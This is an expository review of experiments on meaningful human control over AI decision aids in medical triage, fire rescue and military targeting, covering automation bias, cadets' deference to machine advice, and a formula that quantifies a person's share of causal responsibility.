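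Participants first run the unit alone, then with a program in three arrangements. In the advice arrangement, the program shows statistics from other patients and recommends a destination, but the participant decides. In the shared arrangement, the program handles some patients and leaves the difficult ones to the participant, who can change how the patients are divided. In the autonomous arrangement, the participant answers questions about their priorities beforehand, and the program decides for every patient.

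Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, first tried this with seven healthcare professionals, who thought aloud while they worked and were interviewed afterwards. Four had done triage as volunteers, for example for the Red Cross, and three worked in hospitals. The participants rated the simulation's realism at about 76 out of 100. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, reported a larger experiment with 21 educated adults, whose average age was 27. They excluded anyone with a medical background.

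In the larger experiment, the program used the same formula for sharing and for the autonomous arrangement:

score = symptom points + (age + profession + fitness + gender + marital status) / 5

Mild symptoms earn one point, moderate symptoms two and severe symptoms three. Each of the other five values lies between −1 and +1, and most depend on what the participant said should count. Patients who score 3 or more go to intensive care, those who score at least 2 but less than 3 go to the ward, and those who score below 2 go home. Suppose a participant wants to favour older people, women, married people and healthcare workers, and the patient is a single male librarian of 28 with moderate symptoms and low fitness. His other five values average −0.8, which lowers his score from 2 to 1.2. He goes home, although his symptoms alone would have earned him a ward bed.

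When several patients have scores within half a point of each other, the sharing program passes those patients to the participant. It also alerts the participant when it has to give a patient less care than their score warrants because there are too few beds.

### How to measure control

Van den Bosch and colleagues split meaningful human control into subjective, normative and moral control, and measured each in a different way.

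Subjective control is how far people feel in control. After each round, participants rated statements about the process, such as whether they had kept an overview of the patients. They also reviewed four randomly chosen decisions and said how content they were with them.

Normative control is the power to make the team follow rules that an outside authority has set. The researchers measured it as the proportion of decisions that complied with a simplified version of the Dutch triage guidelines. For each of the 64 patient cards, an ambulance nurse with over 20 years' experience marked which of the three destinations would comply.

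Moral control is the power to make the team act on one's own values. Participants had said whether age, gender, marital status and profession should influence who gets a bed, and in which direction. If someone favoured married patients, sending a married patient to intensive care scored +1, to the ward 0 and home −1. The researchers averaged these scores over the sixteen patients.

The normative measure reflects results more directly than it reflects human control. A program that nobody supervised could score 100% by following the guidelines. Van den Bosch and colleagues call compliance a weak measure because a team may comply by coincidence. The nurse also judged each card without knowing how many beds were free. A participant who gave a very ill but fit patient a ward bed, to keep the last intensive care bed for someone sicker, could therefore lose marks for a sensible decision. The researchers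 believe that participants planned ahead in this way, but they cannot confirm it from their data.

The moral measure comes closer to capturing tracking, the requirement that a system respond to human reasons, but it can't always distinguish one reason from another. A participant who has expressed a preference for married people may give a married patient an intensive care bed only because the patient's symptoms are severe, and the decision still scores +1.

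### Results of the larger experiment

Participants felt about equally in control under all four arrangements. Their satisfaction with the decisions they reviewed averaged 3.1 and did not differ significantly between arrangements either. Van den Bosch and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people could exercise more control when the machine advises or shares decisions. They base this on the results for the guidelines and patient outcomes, which did differ between arrangements.

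| Arrangement | Compliance with the guidelines | Surviving patients | Moral burden participants reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Lowest | Fewer than with advice or sharing | Higher than in the autonomous arrangement |
| Advice | Second highest | More than alone or autonomous | Higher than in the autonomous arrangement |
| Sharing | Highest | More than alone or autonomous | Higher than in the autonomous arrangement |
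| Autonomous program | Not significantly different from person alone | Not significantly different from person alone | Lowest |

Across all arrangements, only 54% of decisions complied. The researchers had made full compliance impossible by sending in more severely ill patients than there were beds. The moral control scores were all close to zero, between −0.22 and +0.12, so participants' stated values had no visible effect on who got a bed, even when the program had those values built in. Van den Bosch and colleagues blame their questionnaire, since people may answer a blunt question about marital status without much thought. Participants may also have had no firm views.

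The most useful comparison is between the shared and autonomous arrangements, because both used the same program. When people took over the close calls, the team complied more often and more patients survived. This gives the argument from context a little support, since a formula is most likely to leave something out in close calls.

Weaknesses in the experiment could account for part of the difference. Each arrangement had its own series of sixteen patients. The researchers made the four series similar, but if the sharing series was slightly easier, sharing would look better than it is. Everyone also worked alone first, so practice may explain some of the improvement with the program's help. The autonomous program was a short formula that did no better than untrained people, so its poor result is weak evidence of how software that outperforms experienced medics would perform.

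### Feeling responsible for someone else's decision

The seven professionals in the earlier study felt less responsible as the program did more. On a five-point scale, they rated their responsibility for the patients' well-being at 4.58 with advice and 4.16 with sharing, and they felt it least when the program decided alone. They had set the program's priorities, and some noticed that it was following those priorities, but none felt that this gave them control. One said that he or she had no role in the decisions and so was not part of a team at all.

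This is a problem for any plan to control a machine mainly through instructions given beforehand. Such control can satisfy the tracing condition only if someone accepts that he is answerable for the machine. The professionals had given the instructions but did not accept responsibility for what followed. People who don't accept responsibility may also stop watching the machine, and several of the seven lost the motivation to supervise it.

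However, the autonomous arrangement was also the only one that gave participants no way to overrule the program. Six of the seven liked it least for that reason, and the seventh would have accepted it if a person could step in. Their discomfort may therefore have come more from the missing override than from the program's independence. Everyone also tried the arrangements in the same order, with the autonomous one last, so tiredness could have played a part.

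When the program shared the work, five of the seven participants found it hard to keep an overview, because they could no longer use the beds it filled. They felt that they had to watch its patients as well as their own. Sharing was meant to reduce work, but it did so only for the other two, who trusted the program with its patients, stopped checking on them and had more time for their own.

Most of the professionals still preferred to get advice and decide for themselves, although the counts vary within the paper. In one count, five of the seven ranked advice first. Four were interested in sharing decisions with the machine, especially once the technology had matured.

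### Explanations that nobody had time to read

The program could show its confidence level, the facts about a patient that had counted most, or the reasons for recommending one destination over another. Designers hope such explanations will help people trust a program when it is right and correct it when it is wrong.

The professionals hardly used the explanations. Reading them took time, and patients kept arriving and getting worse. One said of the autonomous program, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients". Afterwards they described the explanations as useful, and rated those in the advice arrangement at 3.38 out of 5 on average. They most valued a plain figure, the patient's chance of survival under each kind of care, which the researchers had not intended as an explanation.

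People most often asked for an explanation when they disagreed with the program. That helps someone who has already noticed a possible error, but not someone who initially made the same mistake as the program.

Van der Waa and colleagues had built the advice from the choices of ten people with no medical expertise, but the professionals assumed that it reflected what doctors in general would do. Many took disagreement with the advice as a sign that they should change their minds. "All those other doctors probably know best," one of them said. Another skipped the explanations because of the same assumption. Experienced professionals were therefore deferring to laypeople without knowing it. A line on the screen about where the advice came from might have helped more than an explanation of how the program weighed each patient's age.

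### Biased advice

*Intelligent decision support in medical triage* (van der Stigchel, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) used a similar pandemic triage task to test whether people correct a biased program. The program gave sound advice in one condition and biased advice in the other. The results suggested that participants did not correct the bias, but the article calls the study exploratory and says only that people "may not be sufficiently in control" to do so. A master's thesis on what appears to be the same experiment, *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents* (van der Stigchel, 2021), concludes more firmly that participants were not resilient to the bias. The program in the thesis gave no explanations. Explanations might have helped, but the professionals' habits in the earlier study give little reason to expect that.

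In *Do as AI say*, physicians of all levels of expertise often failed to reject inaccurate diagnostic advice, whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human colleague. Those with less expertise in the task were especially likely to agree with whatever advice they received. AI advice may therefore be no more persuasive than human advice. But a biased program can cause errors in the same direction at every hospital that buys it, not just in the one department that a biased colleague would advise.

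The aim is what *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) calls appropriate reliance, which means relying on a system when it is correct and disregarding it when it is not. People can do this only if they have some independent evidence of whether the system is correct. Participants in the simulator had the same card as the program, plus their own medical knowledge, which for most of them was limited.

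### When the machine chooses what to hand over

When people and machines share decisions, they need a rule for which ones a person should make. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, studied such a rule in a simulated fire modelled on the Rotterdam fire brigade's work with its firefighting robot. The 72 participants, nearly all under 35, came from a university and from personal contacts. Each supervised a robot as it searched 14 offices for victims, then repeated the task with a second robot. The decisions included whether to put out a fire before evacuating someone and whether to send firefighters in to rescue a critically injured person.

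The robots estimated how morally sensitive each decision was on a scale from 0 to 6. The researchers had asked firefighters which facts mattered and then had 54 people rate different situations. For sending in a rescuer, the ratings produced this formula:

sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.05R − 1.91T − 0.48D

R is the number of minutes the building can still withstand the fire. T is 1 if the temperature is below the safety threshold, and D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire. Otherwise, each is 0. With 40 minutes left, a temperature above the threshold and a victim far from the source, the sensitivity is 6.47 − 2.00, or 4.47.

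The more cautious robot handed over every decision above 3.5, so it would ask the participant whether to send in the rescuer. The more autonomous one handed over only those above 5.0, so it would make that decision itself. The people who rated the situations had become uncomfortable with machine decisions at about 4.2, so they would have wanted a person to make this one. Participants could take back any decision or give one away.

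The cautious robot handed over about 71% of decisions and the autonomous one about 19%. Only 38 of the 72 participants noticed a difference between the robots. Of those, 22 preferred the cautious one and 11 the autonomous one. Across the whole group, participants considered the cautious robot more ethical and agreed more with how it divided the decisions, but did not consider it more competent.

Verhagen and colleagues also scored each participant's meaningful human control on five measures: how much control the participant felt, awareness of the situation, understanding of the robot, whether the participant stepped in when appropriate, and a sense of moral responsibility. They used the lowest of the five as the overall score, reasoning that control is only as good as its weakest part. The average overall score was 51% with the cautious robot and 47% with the autonomous one. Poor understanding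 of the robot was the most common reason for a low score.

Part of this small gap comes from how the researchers defined appropriate behaviour. Participants could earn full marks for intervention with the cautious robot by leaving its choices alone, but with the autonomous robot they had to take back every decision with a sensitivity between 4.2 and 5.0. They took back only 27% of those decisions. This figure is more informative than the combined score because it shows that people who had the authority and a button to intervene still let the machine keep about three in four of the decisions that the study's standard assigned to a person.

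Some participants saw only the basic facts and the sensitivity estimate. Others also saw how much each fact had contributed to that estimate, and a third group saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option. The third group took back more decisions, particularly the sensitive ones. Unlike the explanations in the pandemic simulator, which people often had to look up, the explanations of consequences came with the message that assigned the decision, and they described what might happen to the victim. They did not significantly raise the overall control score or people's trust in the robots. The researchers had also written them by hand, knowing in advance how the simulated fire could develop. A real robot would have to predict the consequences itself, and a wrong prediction could mislead the supervisor.

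### An AI system as lead medic

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) has tested whether people would let an AI system take over triage decisions. It worked with DARPA and drew on the agency's In the Moment programme, which studies whether AI can reflect individual people's preferences and priorities. The trial, which Langford described in the *UK Defence Journal*, took place in October 2025 at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at RAF Brize Norton, with simulated mass casualties.

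The researchers first assessed how each participant made decisions, such as how they weighed the number of lives saved against quality of life, or whether they favoured people because of their role or affiliation. They then set up AI systems that either matched or contradicted those tendencies, and had them act as the lead medic. Participants reviewed the triage decisions and said whether they would trust the medic enough to delegate to it. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI system.

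Hiding the source of the decisions lets researchers see how people respond to the decisions themselves, since a dislike of machines might lead people to reject good decisions and admiration might lead them to accept bad ones. But it also limits what researchers can conclude, because someone who would delegate to an apparent human colleague has not agreed to delegate to software, and could reasonably change his mind on learning the truth.

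The analysis was still under way when Langford reported on the trial, so it is too early to say whether matching made people more willing to delegate. Even if it did, that would not make delegation safe, because a medic who tends to favour his own unit may trust an AI system that makes the same mistake. A trial therefore has to measure quality of care separately from agreement with the user.

Matching software to a person's values has become technically easy, at least in written scenarios. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) introduced triage scenarios whose possible answers reflect different degrees of an attribute, such as fairness or willingness to take risks. *ALIGN* (2025) uses written instructions to make a language model favour a chosen attribute. In one example, a thief is hurt worse than the person who tried to stop him. Without the instructions, the model treats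 the thief first. When instructed to give weight to moral desert, or what people deserve, it treats the other person first and cites that person's "moral merit". SALT and START do not consider moral desert. Whoever writes the instructions can therefore change who gets treated first, and an operator who sees only the final ranking might never find out.

### What a person adds to accuracy

A study of whether a person improves a machine's decisions has to compare the person alone, the machine alone and the two together. Many studies don't test the machine alone, so they can show only that people decide better with the machine's help than without it.

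*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* compares people without medical training, working alone and with software, with the software by itself at judging how urgently someone needed care. People were more accurate with a good symptom-checking app than without it, but not quite as accurate as the app by itself. They often ignored its wrong recommendations, as a human check should, but they must also have rejected some correct ones, or they would have done at least as well as the app. Leaving the final decision to them therefore made triage slightly less accurate than following the app. People using ChatGPT did no better than they did alone.

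In the pandemic simulator, by contrast, the sharing team complied with the guidelines more often than either the participants or the formula did alone. The quality of the software may explain the difference, since people had much more to add to a crude formula than to a good app. The division of work probably mattered too, because the participants and the formula handled different patients in the simulator, whereas users of the app could overrule it on every case, including those where it was more reliable than they were.

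Doctors' first judgments can also be wrong. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* includes a case in which the patient's symptoms had passed but the heart tracing showed subtle changes. The correct answer was a full dose of aspirin and referral to an emergency department. At first, only 12% of the physicians chose it, while 62% wanted an urgent stress test within two or three days and 26% would have seen the patient again a week later. Many of the trial's gains after AI assistance came on this question. A rule that a doctor's first judgment always overrides the machine's advice would do harm in cases that most doctors get wrong.

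In *How large language model-powered conversational agents influence decision making*, 49 laypeople made better triage decisions after talking to a language model, and the less confident ones changed their answers most. This helps if the unsure people are also the ones who are wrong. But overconfident people with wrong answers benefit less, and hesitant people with right answers are easier to talk out of them.

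Accuracy also depends on which errors count as worse. A single accuracy figure can treat overtriage the same as sending a dying person home. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) found that much of a deployed triage tool's unsafe behaviour arose because nobody had specified how to weigh underrating a patient's urgency against overrating it. Plain-language instructions about this trade-off moved capable models towards the stated priorities. In such a system, a person may contribute more by setting the trade-off in advance than by reviewing individual cases in a hurry. A rescue agency could debate and publish this setting, although the Dutch professionals' reactions suggest that the people on duty might not feel responsible for the results.

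### What a person costs in time

Patients in the pandemic simulator deteriorated while they waited, so the number of survivors already reflects the harm done by slow decisions. Teams in which a person decided with advice still lost fewer patients than the autonomous program did. At sixteen patients per round, the benefit of the person's judgment apparently outweighed the harm from the delay. One of the seven professionals did see a drawback in sharing, and deliberately left patients with the program so that they would get care sooner.

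In the simulated fires, the cautious robot asked for far more human decisions than the autonomous one, yet participants rescued about the same proportion of victims with both. This is weak evidence that asking for human decisions doesn't reduce the number of victims saved, because the researchers had designed the task so that most participants could save everyone in time. Only a harder task, in which a short delay would kill some victims, could show whether those decisions lead to more deaths.

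Human control could also take much longer when there are more casualties. A person who needs 20 seconds for each decision takes about five minutes over sixteen patients and almost three hours over 500. Van der Waa and colleagues mention that poor communication may make live human control impossible in underground search and rescue. A robot that loses contact inside the collapsed section of a chemical plant can either wait for approval until the link returns or act on the instructions people gave it before it went in.

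## Attack-decision experiments: how far people follow a machine

Requiring a person to approve attacks protects the people those attacks would endanger only if the approver sometimes rejects the machine's recommendations. Experimenters can test whether people do this by giving them wrong advice and counting how often they follow it. In the triage simulator, experienced professionals often deferred to advice produced by laypeople. Experiments on attack decisions have had more mixed results. People usually deferred to a robot that disagreed with them, although it was only guessing, but cadets who watched video clips almost entirely ignored a computer's labels.

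### A robot that guessed

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people from a university, and then with 423 people online. Neither group was a sample of soldiers. Each participant saw eight grey images in turn, each for 0.65 seconds. Four carried an enemy symbol and four a civilian one. One image then returned without its symbol, and the participant had to say which kind it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile or withdraw. The researchers reminded participants that errors could mean the deaths of children. Each person did this 12 times and never learned which answers had been right.

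The robot's opinions were random. Participants changed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the laboratory and 67.3% online when the robot disagreed, but almost never when it agreed. Decisions about firing followed the same pattern, with participants reversing them in 61.9% of disagreements in the laboratory and 66.7% online.

In the laboratory, participants' first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8% when the robot disagreed. Online, it fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than chance. The robot's random advice could reduce accuracy this much because participants' first answers were usually right, so the robot was usually wrong when it disagreed. In the laboratory, it was right in only about 28% of disagreements.

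The robot's appearance hardly mattered. A life-sized humanoid in the room had no more influence than one on a screen. Online, people changed their identification in 68% to 69% of disagreements with two talkative robots, one of which looked like a machine. They did so in 65% of disagreements with a robot that only displayed its answer as text. Making military software look less human would therefore do little to stop people from deferring to it.

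Participants who changed their answers had been less confident beforehand (about 49 out of 100) than those who kept them (66). This is sensible, since an unsure person has more reason to listen. But those who kept an answer after the robot agreed also became about 16 points more confident, although its agreement carried no information. An analyst with doubts about the delivery driver could likewise lose them after a worthless second opinion.

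### When it is reasonable to follow a machine

It is reasonable to change one's mind when a better judge disagrees. Overreliance means following a machine further than the available evidence of its accuracy supports. Whether someone relied too much depends on what they had reason to believe at the time, not on whether a particular recommendation turned out to be right. By this standard, Holbrook and colleagues' participants relied on the robot too much. It had told them that it could make mistakes, and they had seen no proof of its skill, yet the online participants rated it as more capable of the task than themselves (3.78 against 2.85 out of 5).

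Suppose that software labels a man an enemy and an analyst thinks he is a civilian. If each is equally accurate about fighters and civilians, and they make their errors independently, the chance that the software is right is:

chance = f × m × (1 − h) / [f × m × (1 − h) + (1 − f) × (1 − m) × h]

f is the share of fighters among the people under observation, m is the software's accuracy and h is the analyst's accuracy. The results below are for an analyst who is right 72% of the time, as the laboratory participants were.

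| Software's accuracy | Share of fighters | Chance that the software is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Half | 28% |
| 90% | Half | 78% |
| 90% | One in ten | 28% |

Whether an analyst should accept the software's assessment over their own depends on where the software is used. Where nine in ten people are civilians, a program that is right 90% of the time will still mislabel many of them as fighters. An analyst who knows only the accuracy figure from the manufacturer's tests can't tell how far to rely on the program.

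Even if the software has a 78% chance of being right, there is a 22% chance that the man is a civilian. The analyst could reasonably think the software is probably right and still refuse to attack, because killing a civilian is a worse error than letting a fighter go.

### Cadets who ignored the labels

Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, got a very different result with cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy. There were 54 cadets in the first round and 27 in the second, and four of the 81 said they had combat experience. Each cadet played a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip, a stranger appeared and took out a weapon, a camera or a phone, and the cadet either shot or held fire. Some clips carried labels like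 those of vision AI, software that detects and names objects on a screen, and some of these labels were wrong.

The labels had no significant effect on whether cadets made the right decision. In the first round, cadets were right 78.6% of the time with correct labels, 78.2% with none and 75.9% with incorrect ones. The researchers suspected that the footage was so clear that nobody needed help, so they darkened and blurred it for the second round. Cadets then made more errors, but the labels still had no significant effect. Only 27 people took part in that round, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect.

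The cadets could keep watching the stranger, whereas Holbrook's participants had to remember a symbol they had seen for less than a second. Many cadets also said they stopped trusting the labels after spotting the first error, but Holbrook's participants had no way to spot one. The two experiments suggest that people follow a machine most when they are least able to check it. An analyst who knows the delivery driver only through intercepted calls and a confidence score is closer to Holbrook's participants than to the Australian gunners.

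Ignoring the machine can also lead to fatal mistakes. In one set of clips, the stranger's camera had an unusual shape. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate the chance of a correct decision when the footage was clear, the stranger wore military clothing and the label was incorrect. It was 94% when he held a rifle and 32% when he held the camera, where the wrong decision was to shoot him. A correct "camera" label might have saved him if the cadets had trusted it, but correct labels did not significantly improve their decisions.

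### Who is most inclined to follow

People's knowledge of AI may explain some of these differences. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tried to reconcile research on automation bias and algorithm aversion, the reluctance to trust a program, especially when the stakes are high. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national security setting. The participants represented each country's general public, not its armed forces. Some had help from a human and others from an AI system, which the researchers described as either highly competent or less so.

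Horowitz and Kahn report that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little, then levelled off among those who knew the most. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate their ability. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and the adviser's stated competence also affected the results.

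A short course on AI could therefore make a suspicious soldier overconfident, although the experiment does not establish this because it compared people who already differed in knowledge and did not track anyone as they learned. The result still gives armies a reason to test whether their training makes soldiers better at judging when the software is wrong, and not only more willing to use it.

### An aggressive adviser and a conservative one

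Holbrook's participants had to identify a target correctly. Later experiments with soldiers added cases in which the facts on the screen gave reasons both for and against attacking. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), from the Royal Military Academy of Belgium and partner universities, cadets played drone operators. They saw whether enemies were present and how high the risk of collateral damage was, then decided whether to attack. Two kinds of scenario posed no moral difficulty, while a third required weighing a military gain against harm to others. The cadets worked without AI, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative AI.

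The AI's advice influenced the cadets' decisions in the morally difficult scenarios. So, as in triage, whoever sets the software's priorities can affect the outcome, even if operators keep full authority to refuse its advice.

This is evidence of influence, but not necessarily of overreliance, because a hard moral case may have no agreed answer. The supplement to *Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint on a similar drone task, describes how researchers found such cases. Five officers rated 128 situations and judged 55 morally demanding. Five other officers then said whether they would attack in each of those, and the researchers kept 15 in which at least one would attack. A cadet who changes his mind in one of these cases may be giving in to a machine, or may have noticed a consideration he had overlooked. To know which, researchers would need his reasons as well as his choice.

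### Feeling responsible and feeling like the cause

The Belgian researchers also studied the sense of agency, the feeling of causing an event. They measured it explicitly, through the cadets' reports of responsibility, and implicitly, through a method that did not involve asking about responsibility.

Implicit measures of this kind usually rely on temporal binding. A participant presses a button, observes an outcome such as a tone a moment later, and estimates the interval between the two. People tend to judge the interval as shorter when they chose the action than when somebody made them do it. Researchers therefore treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

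Cadets reported less responsibility when they worked with either AI, including the conservative one. The implicit measure indicated a stronger sense of agency in morally difficult scenarios than in easy ones. The first result compares working with and without AI, while the second compares hard and easy decisions, so the two are compatible. Together they show that a cadet may closely connect his action with its outcome and still feel less responsible for it.

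Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense*, found a more direct split between explicit and implicit sense of agency. In the first of two online experiments, 142 civilians had to stop a growing circle before it turned red and lost them the most points. They worked sometimes alone and sometimes with "Bobby", a virtual partner that could also stop it. When Bobby could act, people felt less in control of the outcome, but their time estimates indicated a stronger sense of agency. A second experiment showed that Bobby had to be able to act, not just be present, to produce this split.

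They suggest that the measures reflect different mental processes. Temporal binding may reflect how strongly the mind unconsciously links an action to its effect. A rating of control is a conscious judgment that takes the circumstances into account, including who else could have acted. A drone operator who presses the button after receiving advice has still pressed it, so his mind may link the press to the explosion as strongly as it would without the advice. When asked how responsible he feels, he can also consider the software that recommended attacking.

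Other researchers dispute that temporal binding measures agency. Le and colleagues cite experiments in which it occurred with involuntary movements and between causally linked events that nobody intended. If they are right, the Belgian result might mean that hard decisions strengthened the perceived link between cause and effect without increasing cadets' sense of agency over the attack. Neither measure establishes who is responsible, because an operator who feels little responsibility may still deserve a great deal of blame.

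### Fifteen seconds or four

Armies adopt such software partly to attack faster, so its effect on decisions may depend on how much time people have. For *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025), Salatino, Prével and colleagues tested 36 cadets and officers of the Belgian military academy in the role of drone pilots. Participants had 15 seconds to decide whether to attack in half of the blocks and 4 seconds in the other half. They worked both with and without AI recommendations, which appeared after they had reviewed the scenario but before they decided.

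The researchers expected the shorter limit to make participants rely more on the AI, but the results do not show this. Participants attacked in 95.8% of scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, 1.8% of those where it was clearly wrong and 60.3% of the morally difficult ones. Scenario type is the only factor they report as affecting the attack rate. But the attack rate is a poor measure of deference, because it may not change if the AI persuades people to attack in some scenarios and hold fire in others.

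Participants did feel slightly less responsible when they had AI or less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated their responsibility at 75.2 without AI and 69.1 with it. Their average rating was 73.3 when they had 15 seconds and 70.8 when they had 4, and the drop was clearest in the morally difficult scenarios. They still felt largely responsible in every condition. Salatino and colleagues interpret the effect of time as support for the idea that pressure may lead to overreliance, but a person can feel less responsible for a rushed decision without having followed anyone's advice.

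The preprint *Split-Second Decisions* comes closer to testing overreliance, because the AI sometimes gave obviously wrong advice. Cadets and officers decided whether to bomb a position. They made wrong and morally questionable choices more often when the AI recommended them, but high time pressure did not make such choices more frequent than low time pressure. Participants also felt less responsible when working with the AI, especially when rushed, although their sense of responsibility seemed to adjust when its advice was wrong.

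Experiments on other tasks have found that time pressure does matter. Salatino and colleagues describe one by Tatasciore and Loft in which people used automated advice to choose uncrewed vehicles for missions. They used the advice less accurately with 12 seconds than with 25 because they caught fewer of its errors. In a luggage screening task by Rieger and Manzey, people performed worse with 4.5 seconds per X-ray than with 9, with or without automated help.

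The kind of error may explain the difference. An operator can almost immediately reject a recommendation to bomb a position with no enemies in it, so extra seconds add little. Discovering that a man's suspicious journeys were deliveries would take much longer. The preprint therefore provides little evidence that a quick review would catch an error hidden in the data behind a recommendation.

### Cadets who received conflicting advice

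In most of these experiments, participants first meet the machine and finish the study on the same day. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), 62 American military cadets first spent three months with an adviser in simulated command exercises. The adviser, a robot for 41 of them and a human for 21, helped to gather intelligence, validate targets and analyse threats. The cadets then faced a written dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save the civilians to doing the reverse. Sacrificing all the civilians meant the fewest deaths overall.

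After giving a first answer, each cadet received written advice to minimise total deaths. Thirty of the 62 changed their answers, including 20 of the 41 advised by a robot and 10 of the 21 advised by a human. The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Sixteen of the 30 returned to their original answer. About a third of all the cadets finished with an answer that protected civilians more than their first answer had, and only one finished with an answer that protected them less.

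The cadets may have followed whatever advice they heard last. Or the first recommendation may have pulled many away from what they believed, and the second let them return to it. Many of the cadets' comments said that soldiers accept the risks of war and civilians do not, which fits the second explanation better. But the experiment cannot show which explanation is right, because every cadet received the advice in the same order and none answered three times without advice.

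Several cadets objected to taking moral advice from software. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. Yet the group advised by the robot changed its answers about as often as the group advised by the human. In a dissertation on moral dilemmas, Wolff also found that AI and human advice had similar effects. But in that study, advice to follow a moral rule changed people's choices, while advice to maximise overall benefit had little effect. The cadets may have been easier to persuade because they could shift one step along a scale rather than choose between two extremes, or because they had worked with the adviser for months.

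### Stakes, rank, fatigue and repeated use

Nobody dies or faces a court martial in a simulation, but participants do seem to take the task seriously. In both of Holbrook's experiments, they were more reluctant to change their minds after identifying someone as a civilian than after identifying someone as an enemy, which suggests that they disliked killing even on a screen. Real stakes might make operators check more carefully, or make them more eager to share the decision with a machine. The experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

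Pressure from superiors may matter as much as the stakes. A cadet in a laboratory can overrule software without contradicting a superior, but an analyst in wartime may know that his commander wants more targets. Medical Xpress (2020) reported an experiment in which civilians showed weaker temporal binding, a measure of the sense of agency, when they were coerced than when they chose freely. Junior cadets showed no such difference, and the researchers thought that working in a strict hierarchy might have weakened their sense of agency. Neuroscience News' *Obeying Orders Lowers Moral Responsibility Perception in the Brain* describes a related experiment in which 19 officer cadets and 24 civilians gave a victim mild shocks, either freely or on orders. The drone experiments did not combine a superior's order with a machine's advice, although an operator may receive both.

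The sessions were also short. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues kept theirs to about 20 minutes and note that real operations can last for hours, causing fatigue that impairs judgment. A tired gunner might rely on labels that he ignored when rested. Some of their cadets also found the clips slow and felt no urgency, so they had more time to judge by eye.

Repeated use could make people trust the software less or more. An operator who notices several errors may start ignoring its advice, as many of the Australian cadets did. One who sees it succeed a thousand times may stop checking and miss the next error. Even the American cadets, who had three months with their adviser, faced only one dilemma. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) examine incidents in aviation and American air defence and warn that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users to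 make obvious errors.

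## Measuring and judging each party's share of responsibility

An analyst who rejects five of the 100 names that software gives him has formally made 100 decisions, but the software may have determined nearly all of them. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), Douer and Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, proposed a formula for the analyst's share of responsibility. It measures causal responsibility, meaning how much the person contributed to the outcome, rather than duty, liability or blame. Their main example is a weapon that finds and classifies targets by itself but involves a person in each attack.

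### The uncertainty left in a person's action

The formula uses entropy, a measure of how hard it is to predict something. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero. A coin that lands heads 95% of the time is easy to predict but not certain, so its entropy is low, about 0.29 bits. In general, if p(x) is the probability of each possible result:

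H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Let X be the person's action, such as attacking or holding fire, and let Y be the machine's output. H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about the action that remains once the output is known. The person's share is the remaining uncertainty divided by the total:

share = H(X | Y) / H(X) = [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

H(X, Y) is the entropy of the action and the output taken together. The share is 0 if someone looking at the machine's screen could always predict what the analyst will do, and 1 if the screen gives no help in predicting it.

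Suppose that software flags half of all the people it examines, and the analyst departs from its output 5% of the time in either direction. He approves attacks on 95% of the people it flags and 5% of the others, which is half of everyone, so H(X) is one bit. For someone who knows the output, his action is as predictable as the coin that lands heads 95% of the time:

H(X | Y) = −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29

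His share is therefore about 0.29. Other patterns of behaviour give these results:

| People the software flags | What the analyst does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Half | Departs from the output 1% of the time, in either direction | 0.08 |
| Half | Departs 5% of the time | 0.29 |
| Half | Departs 10% of the time | 0.47 |
| Half | Departs 50% of the time | 1 |
| Half | Always does the opposite | 0 |
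| One in ten | Departs 5% of the time | 0.49 |
| Half | Rejects 5% of flagged people, never adds anyone | 0.14 |

The analyst's share of responsibility rises quickly at first as he disagrees with the software more often, so even occasional disagreement gives him a substantial share. His share also depends on how many people the software flags. If it flags one person in ten, the people he adds make up about a third of those he approves for attack, and disagreeing at the same 5% rate gives him a share of almost half. An analyst who sees only the flagged names can reject people but not add them, which cuts his share from 0.29 to 0.14.

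### Accuracy, priorities and the loop

To apply the formula to the weapon, Douer and Meyer describe the person and the machine by their sensitivity, or how well each tells targets from things that only resemble them. They assume the person behaves rationally, knows how good the machine is, and has information unrelated to the machine's. A rational person relies more on a better machine, so the person's share of responsibility falls as the machine's sensitivity improves and rises as their own improves.

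The person's share of responsibility falls below 20% when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person, and is close to zero when it is three times as sensitive. The share is close to 100% when the person is three times as sensitive as the machine. When the two are equally good, the person's share is 40% to 60% if both are accurate and 60% to 80% if both are poor, since a poor machine gives the person little reason to change a decision.

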